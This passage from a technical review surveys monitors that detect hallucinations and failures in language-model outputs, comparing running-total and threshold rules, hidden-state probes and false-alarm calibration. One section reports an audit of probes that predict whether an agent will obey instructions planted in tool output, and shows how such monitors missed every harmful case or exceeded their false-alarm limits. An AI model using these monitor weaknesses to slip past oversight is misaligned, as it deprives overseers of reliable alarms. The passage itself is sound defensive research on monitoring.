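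One of Itkin's side experiments does favour a running total on recall. A CUSUM that responds to changes in how the features vary together caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the nonlinear threshold (95% interval 3 to 10) with a similar delay, though only on responses from open models. But this CUSUM also uses a different score, so the gain can't be attributed to accumulation alone.

### Where the evidence is lost

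The recurrent CUSUM's delay is about nine times the theoretical minimum of 1.3 tokens. Itkin attributes a factor of 4.5 to the score, which uses only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 nats per token, and the remaining factor of about two to dependence between neighbouring scores.

Rescaling the score can't change this, and reshaping it barely helps. Itkin reshapes it with *isotonic recalibration*, which replaces each score with the share of tokens at that score level that were hallucinated, while keeping the scores in the same order. This raises the rate by 12%, which would shorten the predicted delay only from 5.9 to 5.3 tokens.

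The factor of 4.5 comes from two losses. Condensing 33 features into a single number loses about three quarters of the estimated evidence. CUSUM then uses roughly 90% of what is left, so Itkin concludes that CUSUM is close to the best possible rule for this score. However, this calculation treats every token's score as new evidence, while neighbouring scores on clean text have a correlation of 0.94. The design suggested earlier, which subtracts old evidence before summing, might therefore do better despite the 90% figure.

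Itkin tried two ways to keep more information by accumulating the detector network's 64 internal numbers. Adding up the best linear combination of them gave a delay of 12.7 tokens, no better than the ordinary score. A test that adapts to whichever direction the numbers move in had a delay of 18.1 tokens, because tracking 64 noisy numbers requires a higher alarm threshold.

Itkin also tried changing the training by adding a penalty for scores that vary a lot on faithful tokens. The variation fell, but the gap between the scores of faithful and hallucinated tokens shrank in proportion. The detection delay, counting misses, fell only from 55.4 to 54.9 tokens. These failures all suggest that the detector needs features that separate the two kinds of token more clearly.

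### One calibrated threshold against E-valuator

Schirmer and colleagues use a very simple monitor. A verifier scores the response so far after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold using a calibration set of responses known to be correct. Suppose there are 99 of these and the false-alarm target is 10%. The basic version, conformal risk control (CRC), picks the highest threshold at which no more than 9 of the 99 would ever trigger an alarm. This keeps the false-alarm rate per response within the target on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version, called UCB for its upper confidence bound, keeps the rate within the target for nearly every calibration set.

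They compared both with two versions of E-valuator, which estimates a likelihood ratio from all the scores so far. The "anytime" version uses the theoretical threshold of $1/\alpha$, and the "PAC" version (for "probably approximately correct") sets its threshold from data. All four monitors received the same scores and calibration responses.

In the first test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B answered MATH problems, getting 90% and 26% right, and a process reward model scored the steps of their solutions. The PAC version and UCB had about the same recall, and CRC had somewhat more than UCB. The anytime version had the highest recall at strict targets, but on Mistral's solutions it exceeded its false-alarm limit at the 5% and 10% targets, which explains part of its advantage there. On average, the single-threshold monitors flagged the wrong solutions they caught about halfway through, and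 the E-valuators flagged theirs much later.

The second test used harmful text, and the best method depended on the verifier. On the FineHarm dataset, where the verifier was a small model trained to recognise harmful content token by token, recall came close to 100% and the single thresholds caught the most. The other dataset contained conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, and its verifier was Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. Recall stayed below 80% there, and the PAC version of E-valuator caught the most. All the monitors stayed within their false-alarm limits on both datasets, and the single thresholds again raised their alarms earlier.

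Schirmer and colleagues conclude that a single threshold is competitive and detects failures sooner. Their recall results support the claim that it is competitive, but their measure of delay has the same weakness as Itkin's, since it averages only over the wrong responses that a monitor caught. For example, suppose that out of 100 wrong solutions, monitor A flags 60 halfway through, while monitor B flags the same 60 at the same point and another 20 when they are 90% complete. Averaged over caught solutions, A's alarms come at 50% of the length and B's at 60%, so A looks faster. If each miss counts as 100%, the averages are 70% for A and 68% for B, so B looks faster. Because the E-valuators caught more wrong solutions in some settings, extra late detections could explain part of their longer average delay.

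The measure also counts from the beginning of the response, not from the error, because the labels don't show where a solution went wrong. An alarm halfway through could come long after the mistake or before it.

Sadhuka and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. On HotpotQA, with a target of 40%, their calibrated single threshold caught 36% of failing runs, while E-valuator caught 78%. The comparison is uneven because the threshold also stopped fewer successful runs, 12% compared with E-valuator's 31%.

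Two other results allow a fairer comparison because both methods caught 84% of failing runs. The verifier's raw score also stopped 60% of successful runs. E-valuator's likelihood ratio, which uses the whole history of scores, stopped 41% with a threshold based on Ville's inequality, almost a third fewer false alarms.

The studies also measure speed differently. Sadhuka and colleagues report the average number of steps that failing runs lasted. This average appears to include runs that never set off an alarm, so higher recall makes a monitor look faster. On HotpotQA, the average was 3.2 steps for E-valuator and 4.3 for the calibrated threshold. Of the other five datasets, the threshold had the lower average only on AIME.

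Verifier quality probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. The HotpotQA verifier had an AUROC of 0.65, and the one that Sadhuka and colleagues used on MATH had 0.69. Schirmer and colleagues' newer verifier allowed recall above 90% on Mistral's solutions at a target near 30%, and with such a clear signal a single low score is often enough. But accumulation also has limits when the signal is very weak, since recall fell sharply for all four monitors when log-probabilities replaced the verifier.

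Some of E-valuator's gains may come from treating each step differently rather than from accumulating evidence. It trains a separate classifier for each step, so it can learn that a score of 0.6 is normal at step 1 but a bad sign at step 5. A monitor with a different threshold for each step could learn this without adding anything up. Schirmer and colleagues suggest such thresholds as future work, and including them in the comparison would show what the earlier scores contribute.

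### When a running total should help more

So far, adding up evidence has made successful alarms come three to five tokens earlier on RAGTruth, with no clear gain in recall. It has also reduced false alarms when a weak verifier scores a whole run. Theory predicts larger gains if each score is weak, the error lasts a long time and the scores are nearly independent.

The table shows how the first condition affects the expected delay after the onset at an ARL of 100. It assumes that the scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, and that the hallucination lasts until the alarm. The CUSUM figures are approximate.

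| Gap between average scores | AUROC | Threshold | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.64 | 28.5 tokens | 13.8 tokens |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.76 | 9.8 tokens | 5.1 tokens |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.92 | 1.7 tokens | 1.2 tokens |

CUSUM halves the delay with a weak score, saving almost 15 tokens, but saves only half a token with a strong one. Moustakides (2014), in *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test*, calculates when CUSUM becomes identical to a plain threshold on each observation. If the averages before and after the change lie 6.18 standard deviations apart, the two rules are the same at any ARL up to 1,000, and the alarm nearly always comes on the first changed observation. By the same formula, an ARL of 100 requires a gap of 4.65 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.9995. At an AUROC of 0.90, typical of the probes described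 earlier, the two rules coincide only up to an ARL of about 5. Even good probes are therefore weak enough for adding up evidence to help in principle.

Whether to add up evidence also depends on how late an alarm can be. Moustakides proves that if only an alarm on the first changed observation counts as a success, a plain threshold is optimal at every ARL. With normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.90, that threshold would catch about 30% of onsets on their first token at an ARL of 100. If the window for a successful alarm is two tokens, the best rule in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* adds the evidence for an onset at the current token to the evidence for an onset one token earlier. When both tokens have a likelihood ratio of 3, the total is 3 + 3 × 3 = 12, but when the earlier token's ratio is only ½, the total is 3 + 3 × ½ = 4.5. In simulations, lengthening the window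 from one observation to three helped much more when the signal was weak.

Adding up evidence across tokens works reliably only when the window is longer than about $\ln(\text{ARL})/D$. For Itkin's recurrent score, this minimum is about 6 tokens at an ARL of 100. Half of the spans in Itkin's companion paper have 5 words or fewer, so many RAGTruth errors end before a running total can make much difference.

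Dependence between scores reduces the gain further. The averages of Itkin's linear score on faithful and hallucinated tokens differ by about 0.8 standard deviations. If the scores were independent, CUSUM should halve the delay, but it saved only about 4.5 tokens out of 30.8, or 15%. The recurrent network's scores on clean text are so strongly correlated that about 22 tokens carry only as much information as one independent reading, so an average span of 11 tokens ends before the monitor gets a second independent reading.

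*Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) studies series in which each reading keeps part of the previous reading's deviation from the average, and finds that CUSUM has difficulty detecting a shift when this correlation is positive. Its method predicts each reading from the previous one and checks the prediction errors. If readings keep 94% of the previous deviation, a lasting shift of 1 produces an error of 1 at the first changed reading but only 0.06 at each later one. Nearly all the evidence then comes at the onset, so the best rule is close to a threshold on a single prediction error. Itkin's scores may behave differently because they average over recent tokens and so probably rise gradually after the onset.

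Long mathematical solutions meet the second condition better than RAGTruth does, because an early mistake can affect everything after it. But adding up scores for separate steps can still go wrong. When a number is misread in step 4, as in the earlier example, steps 5 to 7 each look sound, so their good scores would pull the running total down even though the reasoning is still compromised. This is why Lu and colleagues argue that the state of the reasoning so far is "not a simple accumulation of step-level alarms". Their prefix-level probe combines each step's score with a hidden state that reflects all the earlier steps, so a monitor can threshold the result directly.

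## Whether internal states tell more than the text

Better scores account for most of the speed-up on RAGTruth, and Itkin suggests that hidden-state probes, which that study did not test, could improve the scores further. Reading hidden states also adds little delay. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) timed the capture of one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and found no measurable delay for a single request and a 0.067% delay for a batch of eight. Hidden states may also contain signs of uncertainty that are missing from the text.

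### The same first step, read two ways

In May 2026, Yuan and colleagues tested whether a model's internal states predict errors better than its text does. Their probe on Qwen2.5-3B's first reasoning step, described earlier, predicted wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.787. A classifier that used only the text of the same step reached 0.590. Right and wrong solutions did not differ significantly in length or in how many numbers they contained. When asked to rate its confidence out of 5, the model also gave similar averages, 4.87 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

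The gap of 0.197 shows that this text classifier missed something, but it was a weak classifier. It used TF-IDF, which weights words by how distinctive they are and largely ignores their order, so it treats "x = 2, y = 3" and "x = 3, y = 2" as almost the same. A language model that could follow the algebra would be a stronger baseline. The sample was also small, so the probe's AUROC is as uncertain here as in the earlier comparison. In the looped-model study, a text classifier did slightly better than the probe.

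### Predicting an error without being able to fix it

Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal" because four attempts to use it to correct the model's reasoning failed.

- **Steering.** They subtracted the probe's error direction from the hidden states during generation. Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 6.
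- **Choosing among solutions.** They generated 12 solutions per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. For the 3-billion-parameter model this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. At least one of the 12 solutions was right for 88% of problems.
- **Retrying.** Asking the model to revise every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points. Asking only when the solution really was wrong raised it by 1.
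- **Patching.** They blended hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt. An equal blend reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

Patching is weak evidence about causes, because inserting a state from a different text could disrupt the model regardless of what the state represents. One variant, which subtracted the error direction, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. But these percentages are consistent with a test of only 15 problems, so the gain may be only two more correct answers.

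In the second experiment, which is more informative about monitoring, the probe had an AUROC of 0.953 across different problems but was only slightly better than chance at picking the best of 12 solutions to the same problem. Much of its AUROC therefore probably comes from distinguishing hard problems from easy ones.

Even a perfect alarm raised accuracy by only one point with retries, because the model usually made another mistake when it tried again. A system can still use the alarm to withhold the answer or pass the question to a stronger model, since neither requires the first model to correct its own reasoning.

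### Why the text is enough in principle

Gao gives a short argument against the idea that hidden states contain private information. Let $O$ be all the text the model has processed, including its own output so far, and let $Y$ be the label to predict. With fixed weights $\theta$, the hidden state is a deterministic function of that text, $A = f_\theta(O)$. It follows that

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

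Here $I$ is *mutual information*, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Once the text is known, the hidden state adds no information, because someone with the text and the weights could run the model and recover the state. Any rule $h(A)$ on the hidden state is therefore also a rule on the text, $h(f_\theta(O))$. The random draws that chose each token don't change this, since their results are in the text.

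The same reasoning applies to detection delay. The divergence between faithful and hallucinated hidden states can't exceed the divergence between the texts that produced them, so an ideal text monitor would be at least as fast as an ideal probe. This argument holds only if the monitor has everything the model read. If a service hides its instructions to the model, the hidden states can reflect information that an outside monitor lacks.

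No real monitor is ideal, however. A text classifier trained on a few thousand labelled answers would have to learn facts and rules of algebra that the language model already learned in training. A simple probe can use that knowledge by reading the model's hidden states. The practical question is therefore how much a probe adds to a text monitor that an operator could build.

Gao measured this on tasks other than hallucination. The table shows recall with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate. The text monitor used word statistics. In the last two rows, it also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model.

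| Target | Text monitor | Hidden-state probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| Requests the model will refuse | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Agents that will obey a planted instruction | 5% | 5% | 3% |

The probe helped most where the text monitor was simplest. In the last row, each monitor caught only one or two of 38 cases.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) reports a similar comparison on factual errors. The baseline combined the question, the answer's wording, token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers. One task was to give the catalogue code of a computer-security weakness or attack technique, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a code that doesn't exist. The other was to answer multiple-choice questions about security. The table shows AUROC.

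| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Codes, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

Hidden states alone score highly on the codes, but adding them to the baseline improves its score by at most 0.004. The baseline had little room to improve, partly because the same codes could appear in both training and test data. For Qwen, a classifier given only the codes scored 0.983. The gains are more similar as a share of the baseline's distance from a perfect score, at 14–17% in all four rows.

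A live monitor can't wait for repeated answers, so it might gain more from hidden states. When Li and colleagues removed repeated answers and token probabilities from the baseline, adding hidden states made a larger difference, although the combined detector got worse.

### One model reading another's text

Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with adapters on each of five models and tested it on text from the other four. The AUROC was typically within 0.02–0.04 of the score on text from the probe's own model. The gap should be much larger if the probes detected uncertainty present only in the internal states of the model that wrote the text. Probes on larger models did better on text from all the models, which suggests that the information stored in the model processing the text matters more than whether that model wrote it.

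Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, used the hidden states of a separate language model, the *observer*, instead of the generating model's. The observer processes the source, the question and the finished answer in one pass. They average its middle-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens and apply a linear probe trained on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth responses. Four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached AUROCs of 0.879–0.894 at detecting responses that contain a hallucination. One probe covers all six of RAGTruth's generating models, including GPT-4, whose hidden states are not public. Leaving a generating model out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

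When asked directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported, the same observers scored only 0.418–0.728. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples and the question included none, so this gap doesn't show that the hidden states contained information the observers couldn't express. A fairer comparison is with LettuceDetect, a smaller text model trained on RAGTruth's labels, which scored 0.864. Averaging its score with the best probe's gave 0.924, so the two detectors make partly different mistakes.

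Pooling models that hallucinate at very different rates also raises these scores. The best probe scores 0.857 and LettuceDetect 0.826 when each of the six models is evaluated separately and the results are averaged.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, got much worse results on the same corpus. They tested 22 detection methods on 500 RAGTruth responses, and every AUROC fell between 0.43 and 0.57. The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference. They trained on 80% of each sample, or 400 responses in this case, while their own probe had 49,164 inputs. Rathmayr and colleagues found that even with 15,090 responses, a probe on all the hidden-state dimensions nearly memorised its training data unless they restricted the probe. Some of the 22 methods also needed no labels, and those did poorly on HaluBench, a second set of natural errors, where two supervised probes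 reached 0.91.

*PARALLAX* also gives a reason to distrust many older probe results. In four of its six benchmarks, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple measure of word similarity scored 0.98 without using hidden states. A probe with a similar score there may have learned only differences in wording between the two kinds of answer.

The generating model may still have an advantage at the exact onset of a hallucination. Gupta and Buscaldi compared Mistral 7B's own hidden states with those of the smaller SmolLM2 as SmolLM2 processed Mistral's answers. Their simplest classifier, which could run during generation, had an average precision for onset tokens of 0.172 with Mistral's states and 0.130 with SmolLM2's. A network that also uses later tokens did better with SmolLM2's states (0.242) than with Mistral's (0.221). There were only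 57 onsets, so neither difference is reliable.

In a second test, the simple classifier found onsets in SmolLM2's answers better with Gemma 2's hidden states (57% recall and 42% precision) than with SmolLM2's own (39% and 32%). But using a random set of SmolLM2's layers instead of the chosen ones raised SmolLM2's results to 56% and 36%, so most of the difference in recall may come from the choice of layers.

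An observer can monitor a closed model, but it has to process every token itself. Rathmayr and colleagues' observers took 60–198 milliseconds per finished answer. Their probe would need changes to work during generation, because it averages over the whole answer.

### Token probabilities against a separate verifier

Log-probabilities take the least compute of any internal signal, but they can miss many errors. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests on Mistral 7B's solutions to MATH problems, near a 30% false-alarm limit, monitors caught over 90% of wrong solutions with a separate verifier but only about 50% with log-probabilities. Measures based on the full next-token distribution did no better than log-probabilities.

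The trained verifier used only the text, not Mistral's internals, and clearly beat Mistral's own token probabilities. Schirmer and colleagues didn't include a probe, so this comparison doesn't settle whether hidden states are more informative than the text. Obeso and colleagues did compare probes with the entropy of the next-token distribution. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe caught 65% of invented entities at a 10% false-alarm rate per correct entity, and entropy caught 30%. On short trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B, entropy caught 86% and the probe caught 76%. When a model guesses a one-word answer, the probability of that answer is often low, whereas in long text many harmless choices of wording are uncertain too.

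### Errors the model makes with confidence

Neither signal helps much if the model processes a falsehood the same way it processes a fact. The strong association between Barack Obama and Chicago that lets a model complete true sentences about him may also lead it to write, falsely, that he was born there. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) set out to separate such errors from plain guesses in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*

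Researchers asked Llama 3 8B to finish 12,293 factual sentences, and it got 8,787 wrong. For each error, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error *associated*, meaning that it came from a learned link to the subject. They classed 1,406 errors as associated and the other 7,381 as *unassociated*.

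Existing detectors separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86–0.93, but associated errors with AUROCs of only 0.48–0.69. Training the model to refuse had a similar result, with refusal rates of 82% for unassociated errors and 33% for associated ones.

The sorting method somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because Cheang and colleagues identified associated errors by one of their internal similarities to correct answers. But they found the same resemblance in measurements they hadn't used for sorting, such as the size of the hidden states at the subject's name. Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects. They made up 14% of all answers about the most popular third of subjects and 1% for the least popular, so everyday questions may produce more of them than the overall count suggests.

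Other studies define confidence by the model's output. *HACK* reports that models were highly certain in 9–43% of their hallucinations on questions whose answers they had learned, depending on the model, prompt and measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports about 20% for Mistral in one setting. A probe might still catch some of these errors, since hidden states may look abnormal even when token probability is high. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) found that the internal signs of truth differ between facts a model has learned and facts it hasn't, so a probe trained mostly on guesses about obscure subjects may do poorly on confident errors about famous ones.

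In sequential detection, when true and false tokens overlap, the divergence between them is near zero. The table gives CUSUM's expected delay for other AUROCs and a stricter ARL, under the same assumptions as in the previous section. The first three rows use the ends of Cheang and colleagues' ranges. Their scores are for whole short answers, so the delays are only illustrative.

| AUROC per token | Delay at an ARL of 100 | Delay at an ARL of 12,000 |
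|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 1 token | 3 tokens |
| 0.86 | 2 tokens | 6 tokens |
| 0.69 | 9 tokens | 27 tokens |
| 0.55 | 39 tokens | 270 tokens |

At an AUROC of 0.50, alarms would come no sooner after the onset than false alarms do on faithful text. An AUROC of 0.69 requires 27 tokens at the stricter setting, but the average RAGTruth span has only 11. Making up for the missing evidence takes another source of evidence, not another stopping rule. The claim can be compared with a retrieved document, or with the hidden states of a model that has learned the right birthplace. Neither comparison depends on whether the first model was uncertain.

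### The comparison still to be made

Nobody appears to have repeated Itkin's delay measurements with hidden states. Rathmayr and colleagues scored only finished answers, so they didn't measure delay, and they didn't test the generating models' own states.

RAGTruth could support such a test. Four of its six models have public weights, and feeding each stored answer back through the model that wrote it would recover nearly the same hidden states. Researchers could then train the same kind of classifier, on the same labels, with each of these inputs:

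- text features that don't depend on later words;
- the generating model's log-probabilities;
- the generating model's hidden states;
- the hidden states of another model of similar size;
- all of these together.

Each score would be tested with both a plain threshold and a CUSUM, with alarm levels set on separate clean responses to give the same ARL. An ARL of 100 would allow comparison with Itkin's results, and one of 12,000 would show performance at about one false alarm per 100 responses. The four models' clean test responses contain roughly 120,000 tokens, enough for only about ten false alarms at an ARL of 12,000, so that setting would also need held-out clean training responses. The average delay should include misses, and recall within 11 tokens would show how often an alarm comes while a typical error is still under way.

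Some evidence suggests that using internal states would bring a gain. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling's hidden-state detector had a token-level AUROC of 0.90 on the question-answering portion of RAGTruth. If its scores were normally distributed and independent across tokens, that would correspond to about 1.6 nats per token, twice the rate of Itkin's recurrent network. But the hidden states of neighbouring tokens contain much of the same information, so the real gain could be much smaller.

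If the generating model's states predict hallucinations better than those of an observer model reading the same text, they contain information that a model of similar size can't easily recover from the text. If the two perform equally, operators of closed models can use an observer instead, and the only drawback is the extra compute. Evaluations should also split the results by the probability the generating model gave to the first hallucinated token, because a probe that is fast on average could still miss nearly all the confident errors.

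## Whether the promised false-alarm rate holds in use

An operator who chooses a monitor for its speed also relies on its false-alarm rate, because loosening the threshold makes any monitor faster but causes more false alarms. That rate can mislead if it is calculated per token, since users read whole responses. A rate measured on one set of responses also may not hold for another.

### From tokens to responses

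At Itkin's main setting, an ARL of 100 tokens or 1% per token, independent false alarms would affect about 70% of clean 120-token responses, as calculated earlier. For a per-token rate $p$ and a response of $n$ tokens, the share is

$$R = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Holding $R$ to 5% over 120 tokens requires a per-token false-alarm rate of about 0.043%, or an ARL near 2,300. The theoretical minimum delay then rises from 1.3 tokens to about 2.2. For Itkin's recurrent score, at 0.78 nats per token, the predicted delay rises from 5.9 tokens to about 10, almost the length of an average hallucinated span. Holding $R$ to 5% over a 1,000-token response requires an ARL near 20,000, which raises the predicted delay to 13 tokens.

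Suppose a model writes 100 responses of 120 tokens each, and 35 contain a hallucination, the same share as in RAGTruth's test data. Suppose also that the hallucinations begin after 50 tokens and the monitor catches 10 of them, a recall close to that of Itkin's detectors at an ARL of 100. Itkin tested no ARL above 200, so the second column of the table assumes the same recall.

| | ARL of 100 | ARL of 2,300 |
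|---|---|---|
| False alarms in the 65 clean responses | 46 | 3 |
| Alarms before the onset in the other 35 | 14 | 1 |
| Hallucinations caught | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 14% | 71% |

At an ARL of 100, the monitor flags 46 of the 65 clean responses and 24 of the 35 hallucinated ones, about 70% of each. An alarm would therefore not help the user judge whether a response contains a hallucination. The stricter setting is far more useful, but its 71% precision depends on the assumed recall. If the monitor caught only three hallucinations, fewer than half of its alarms would be correct.

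The estimate that 70% of clean responses contain a false alarm is probably too high, because false alarms cluster in practice. The 65 clean responses contain 7,800 tokens, so an ARL of 100 tokens means 78 false alarms. If these always came in groups of three within one response, they would affect about 21 responses instead of 46. Itkin's recurrent scores should produce such clusters, since neighbouring scores on clean text are strongly correlated. Itkin counts an alarm each time the statistic crosses the threshold and then resets the statistic, so a stretch of faithful text with high scores can trigger several alarms in a row. Counting the clean responses with at least one alarm would give the actual share, but Itkin reports the ARL instead, to match the units of the theory.

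Without assuming independence, Gao gives limits for the per-response rate:

$$p \le R \le \min(1,\, np)$$

The lower limit applies if all the false alarms fall in the same responses, and the upper limit applies if no response has more than one. For 120 tokens at an ARL of 100, the limits are 1% and 100%, a range too wide to be useful. At an ARL of 2,400, the upper limit is 5%. An operator can therefore guarantee a rate of at most 5% for responses of this length without knowing how the scores depend on each other, using an ARL only slightly higher than the independent calculation requires.

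### What each guarantee assumes

Limiting $np$ still requires knowing the true per-token rate. Three methods described earlier control the per-response rate directly, each under a different assumption.

Ville's inequality sets the alarm threshold without a sample of correct responses, but its guarantee holds only if the distribution of the monitor's readings in correct responses is known exactly. An error in the distribution for hallucinated responses only slows detection. Suppose the gambler's bets are slightly too generous, so that in correct responses the fortune grows by 2% per token on average when it should stay level. After 120 tokens, its expected value can reach $1.02^{120} \approx 10.8$, so an alarm at 20 guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 54%, rather than 5%. Over ten reasoning steps, the same 2% error per step raises the limit only to 6.1%. Estimation errors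 therefore matter much more for a monitor that reads every token than for one that reads every step, but even E-valuator, which reads steps, exceeded its limit with this threshold.

Sadhuka et al. and Gao avoid the problem by taking the highest score from each clean case in a sample and using those scores to set the threshold. Each case contributes only one number, so the dependence between neighbouring scores no longer matters. The method still assumes that the sampled cases are independent of each other and come from the same distribution as future clean cases.

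It also needs enough of them. Let $q$ be the score that exactly 5% of clean responses exceed at some point. The strictest threshold that a sample of $n$ responses can supply is the highest score in it. That threshold is too low only if all $n$ responses stayed below $q$, which happens with probability $0.95^n$. To be 95% confident of avoiding this,

$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

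so the operator needs at least 59 clean responses. A 10% limit takes 29 and a 1% limit takes 299. With fewer, no score in the sample is a safe threshold, and the method switches the alarm off.

Using only the minimum of 59 clean cases is a poor choice, because the threshold must then be the highest score, which is very strict. Its false-alarm rate averages only 1.7%, well below the permitted 5%, and this lowers recall. With 372 clean cases, Gao could use the twelfth-highest score for a 5% limit. That limit holds with 95% confidence, so one calibration sample in 20 may yield a threshold that exceeds it. Sadhuka and colleagues account for this by requiring the permitted false-alarm rate and the permitted chance of exceeding it to add up to the target. They assign nine tenths of the target to the rate, which raises the minimum to 116 cases for a 5% target.

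Only independent cases count towards these minimums. Fifty-nine responses of 120 tokens contain about 7,000 tokens but count as 59 cases. RAGTruth has six responses to every input, and a misleading document could raise the scores of all six, so a careful operator would count inputs rather than responses.

Conformal risk control, the basis of the simpler of Schirmer and colleagues' two thresholds, makes the weakest assumption. The calibration responses and the new one need only be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could arrive is equally probable. *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to summaries of medical documents, states the theorem for any loss between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the setting becomes stricter. For false alarms, the loss $L_i$ is 1 if clean response $i$ sets off an alarm and 0 otherwise. The operator then picks the lowest threshold for which

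$$\frac{L_1 + \dots + L_n + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With a 5% target and no alarms in the sample, 19 responses are enough, because 1/20 is 5%. But the 5% rate is guaranteed only on average over possible samples. With 19 independent responses, the true false-alarm rate would be above 5% for 38% of samples and above 10% for 14%. An operator who calibrates once and then serves a million users relies on a single sample, so the version with 59 responses is safer.

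### Gao's audit of monitors for agents

Gao tested sample-based thresholds for hidden-state probes on four tasks. None of the tasks concerns hallucination, so the results are evidence about probes in general. The table shows the number of independent clean cases available for calibration and the probe's false-alarm rate on new cases.

| Event to predict | Clean calibration cases | False alarms, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit |
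|---|---|---|---|
| A request is high-stakes | 69 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| The model will refuse a request | 372 | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| An agent will obey a planted instruction | 100 | 0% | 18.7% |
| A browser agent will fail its task | 23 | no threshold | no threshold |

The last row has 23 cases, fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% limit on false alarms, so the monitor never raised an alarm, despite an AUROC of 0.874. Gao points out that the absence of false alarms is not a success.

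In the third row's test, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B received tool output containing a planted instruction. The monitor had to predict, before the agent's next action, whether the agent would follow that instruction. Gao sampled ten attempts at each case. A case counted as a false alarm if any harmless attempt set off the monitor, and as a detection if any harmful one did.

One probe, which averaged the hidden states over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts. At its 5% setting, it caught none of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt, though with so few cases the true recall could be as high as 9%. A score can rank cases well overall and still fail this way. If 6% of clean cases score higher than every harmful one, a threshold that allows 5% false alarms catches no harmful cases, yet the AUROC can be as high as 0.94. An operator who saw only the probe's AUROC would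 have had no warning of the failure, although the two figures measure slightly different tasks, since the AUROC is for single attempts and the recall is for groups of ten.

The 18.7% false-alarm rate in the table is for another probe, which used only the last token's hidden state. Its threshold came from 100 clean cases and should have kept the rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. It raised false alarms in 14 of 75 clean test cases. Gao calculates that the probability of 14 or more would be only 0.17% if the two sets of cases came from the same distribution. Both sets used the same agent, code and threshold, but the user tasks were different. A monitor that used only text and one that combined text with hidden states both had slightly higher rates, at 20.0%, so the failure wasn't specific to hidden states.

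The text monitor caught 36% of harmful cases at a 5% false-alarm limit when each case had one attempt, but only 5% when each had ten. This comparison is rough because only 14 cases had a harmful first attempt. More attempts give a clean case more chances to set off a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms within the limit. Longer responses should have the same effect on a hallucination monitor.

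False alarms can also be concentrated in one type of task even when the overall rate stays within the limit. At the 5% setting, the text monitor's rate was 2.7% over all cases but 14% on tasks in the messaging service Slack, where both of its false alarms occurred. Two alarms are too few to establish that the rates differ, but none of the guarantees above would rule out such a difference, because each applies only on average over clean cases.

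These results don't show that hidden-state monitors generally fail. The false-alarm limits held in the first two rows, where adding hidden states to the text monitor also raised recall. The planted-instruction test covered one type of attack and had 38 harmful cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set.

### What changes after calibration

New topics are the most obvious way for future responses to differ from the calibration sample. Some of the problems with new topics come from how operators choose the threshold. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of responses to scientific questions contained hallucinations, compared with 2.5% of responses to commonsense questions. Thresholds chosen to maximize F1 on topics with many hallucinations had an F1 of only 0.06 on the commonsense questions, about the same as flagging every response. A threshold set only on clean responses would avoid this failure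 because it doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are, but a smaller share of its alarms would be right on topics where hallucinations are rarer. With a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% per response, about 87% of alarms are right if 35% of responses contain hallucinations, but only 24% if 2.5% do.

A new topic can also make the scores worse at detecting hallucinations. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that detectors based on individual neurons transferred poorly between subjects, sometimes scoring below chance, and concluded that each new domain needs its own labels and a retrained classifier. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports a similar failure between kinds of text. A direction learned from prepared pairs of examples had an AUROC of 0.477 on text the model generated itself. Resetting the threshold would bring the false-alarm rate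 back to 5%, but a score no better than guessing would then catch only about 5% of hallucinations.

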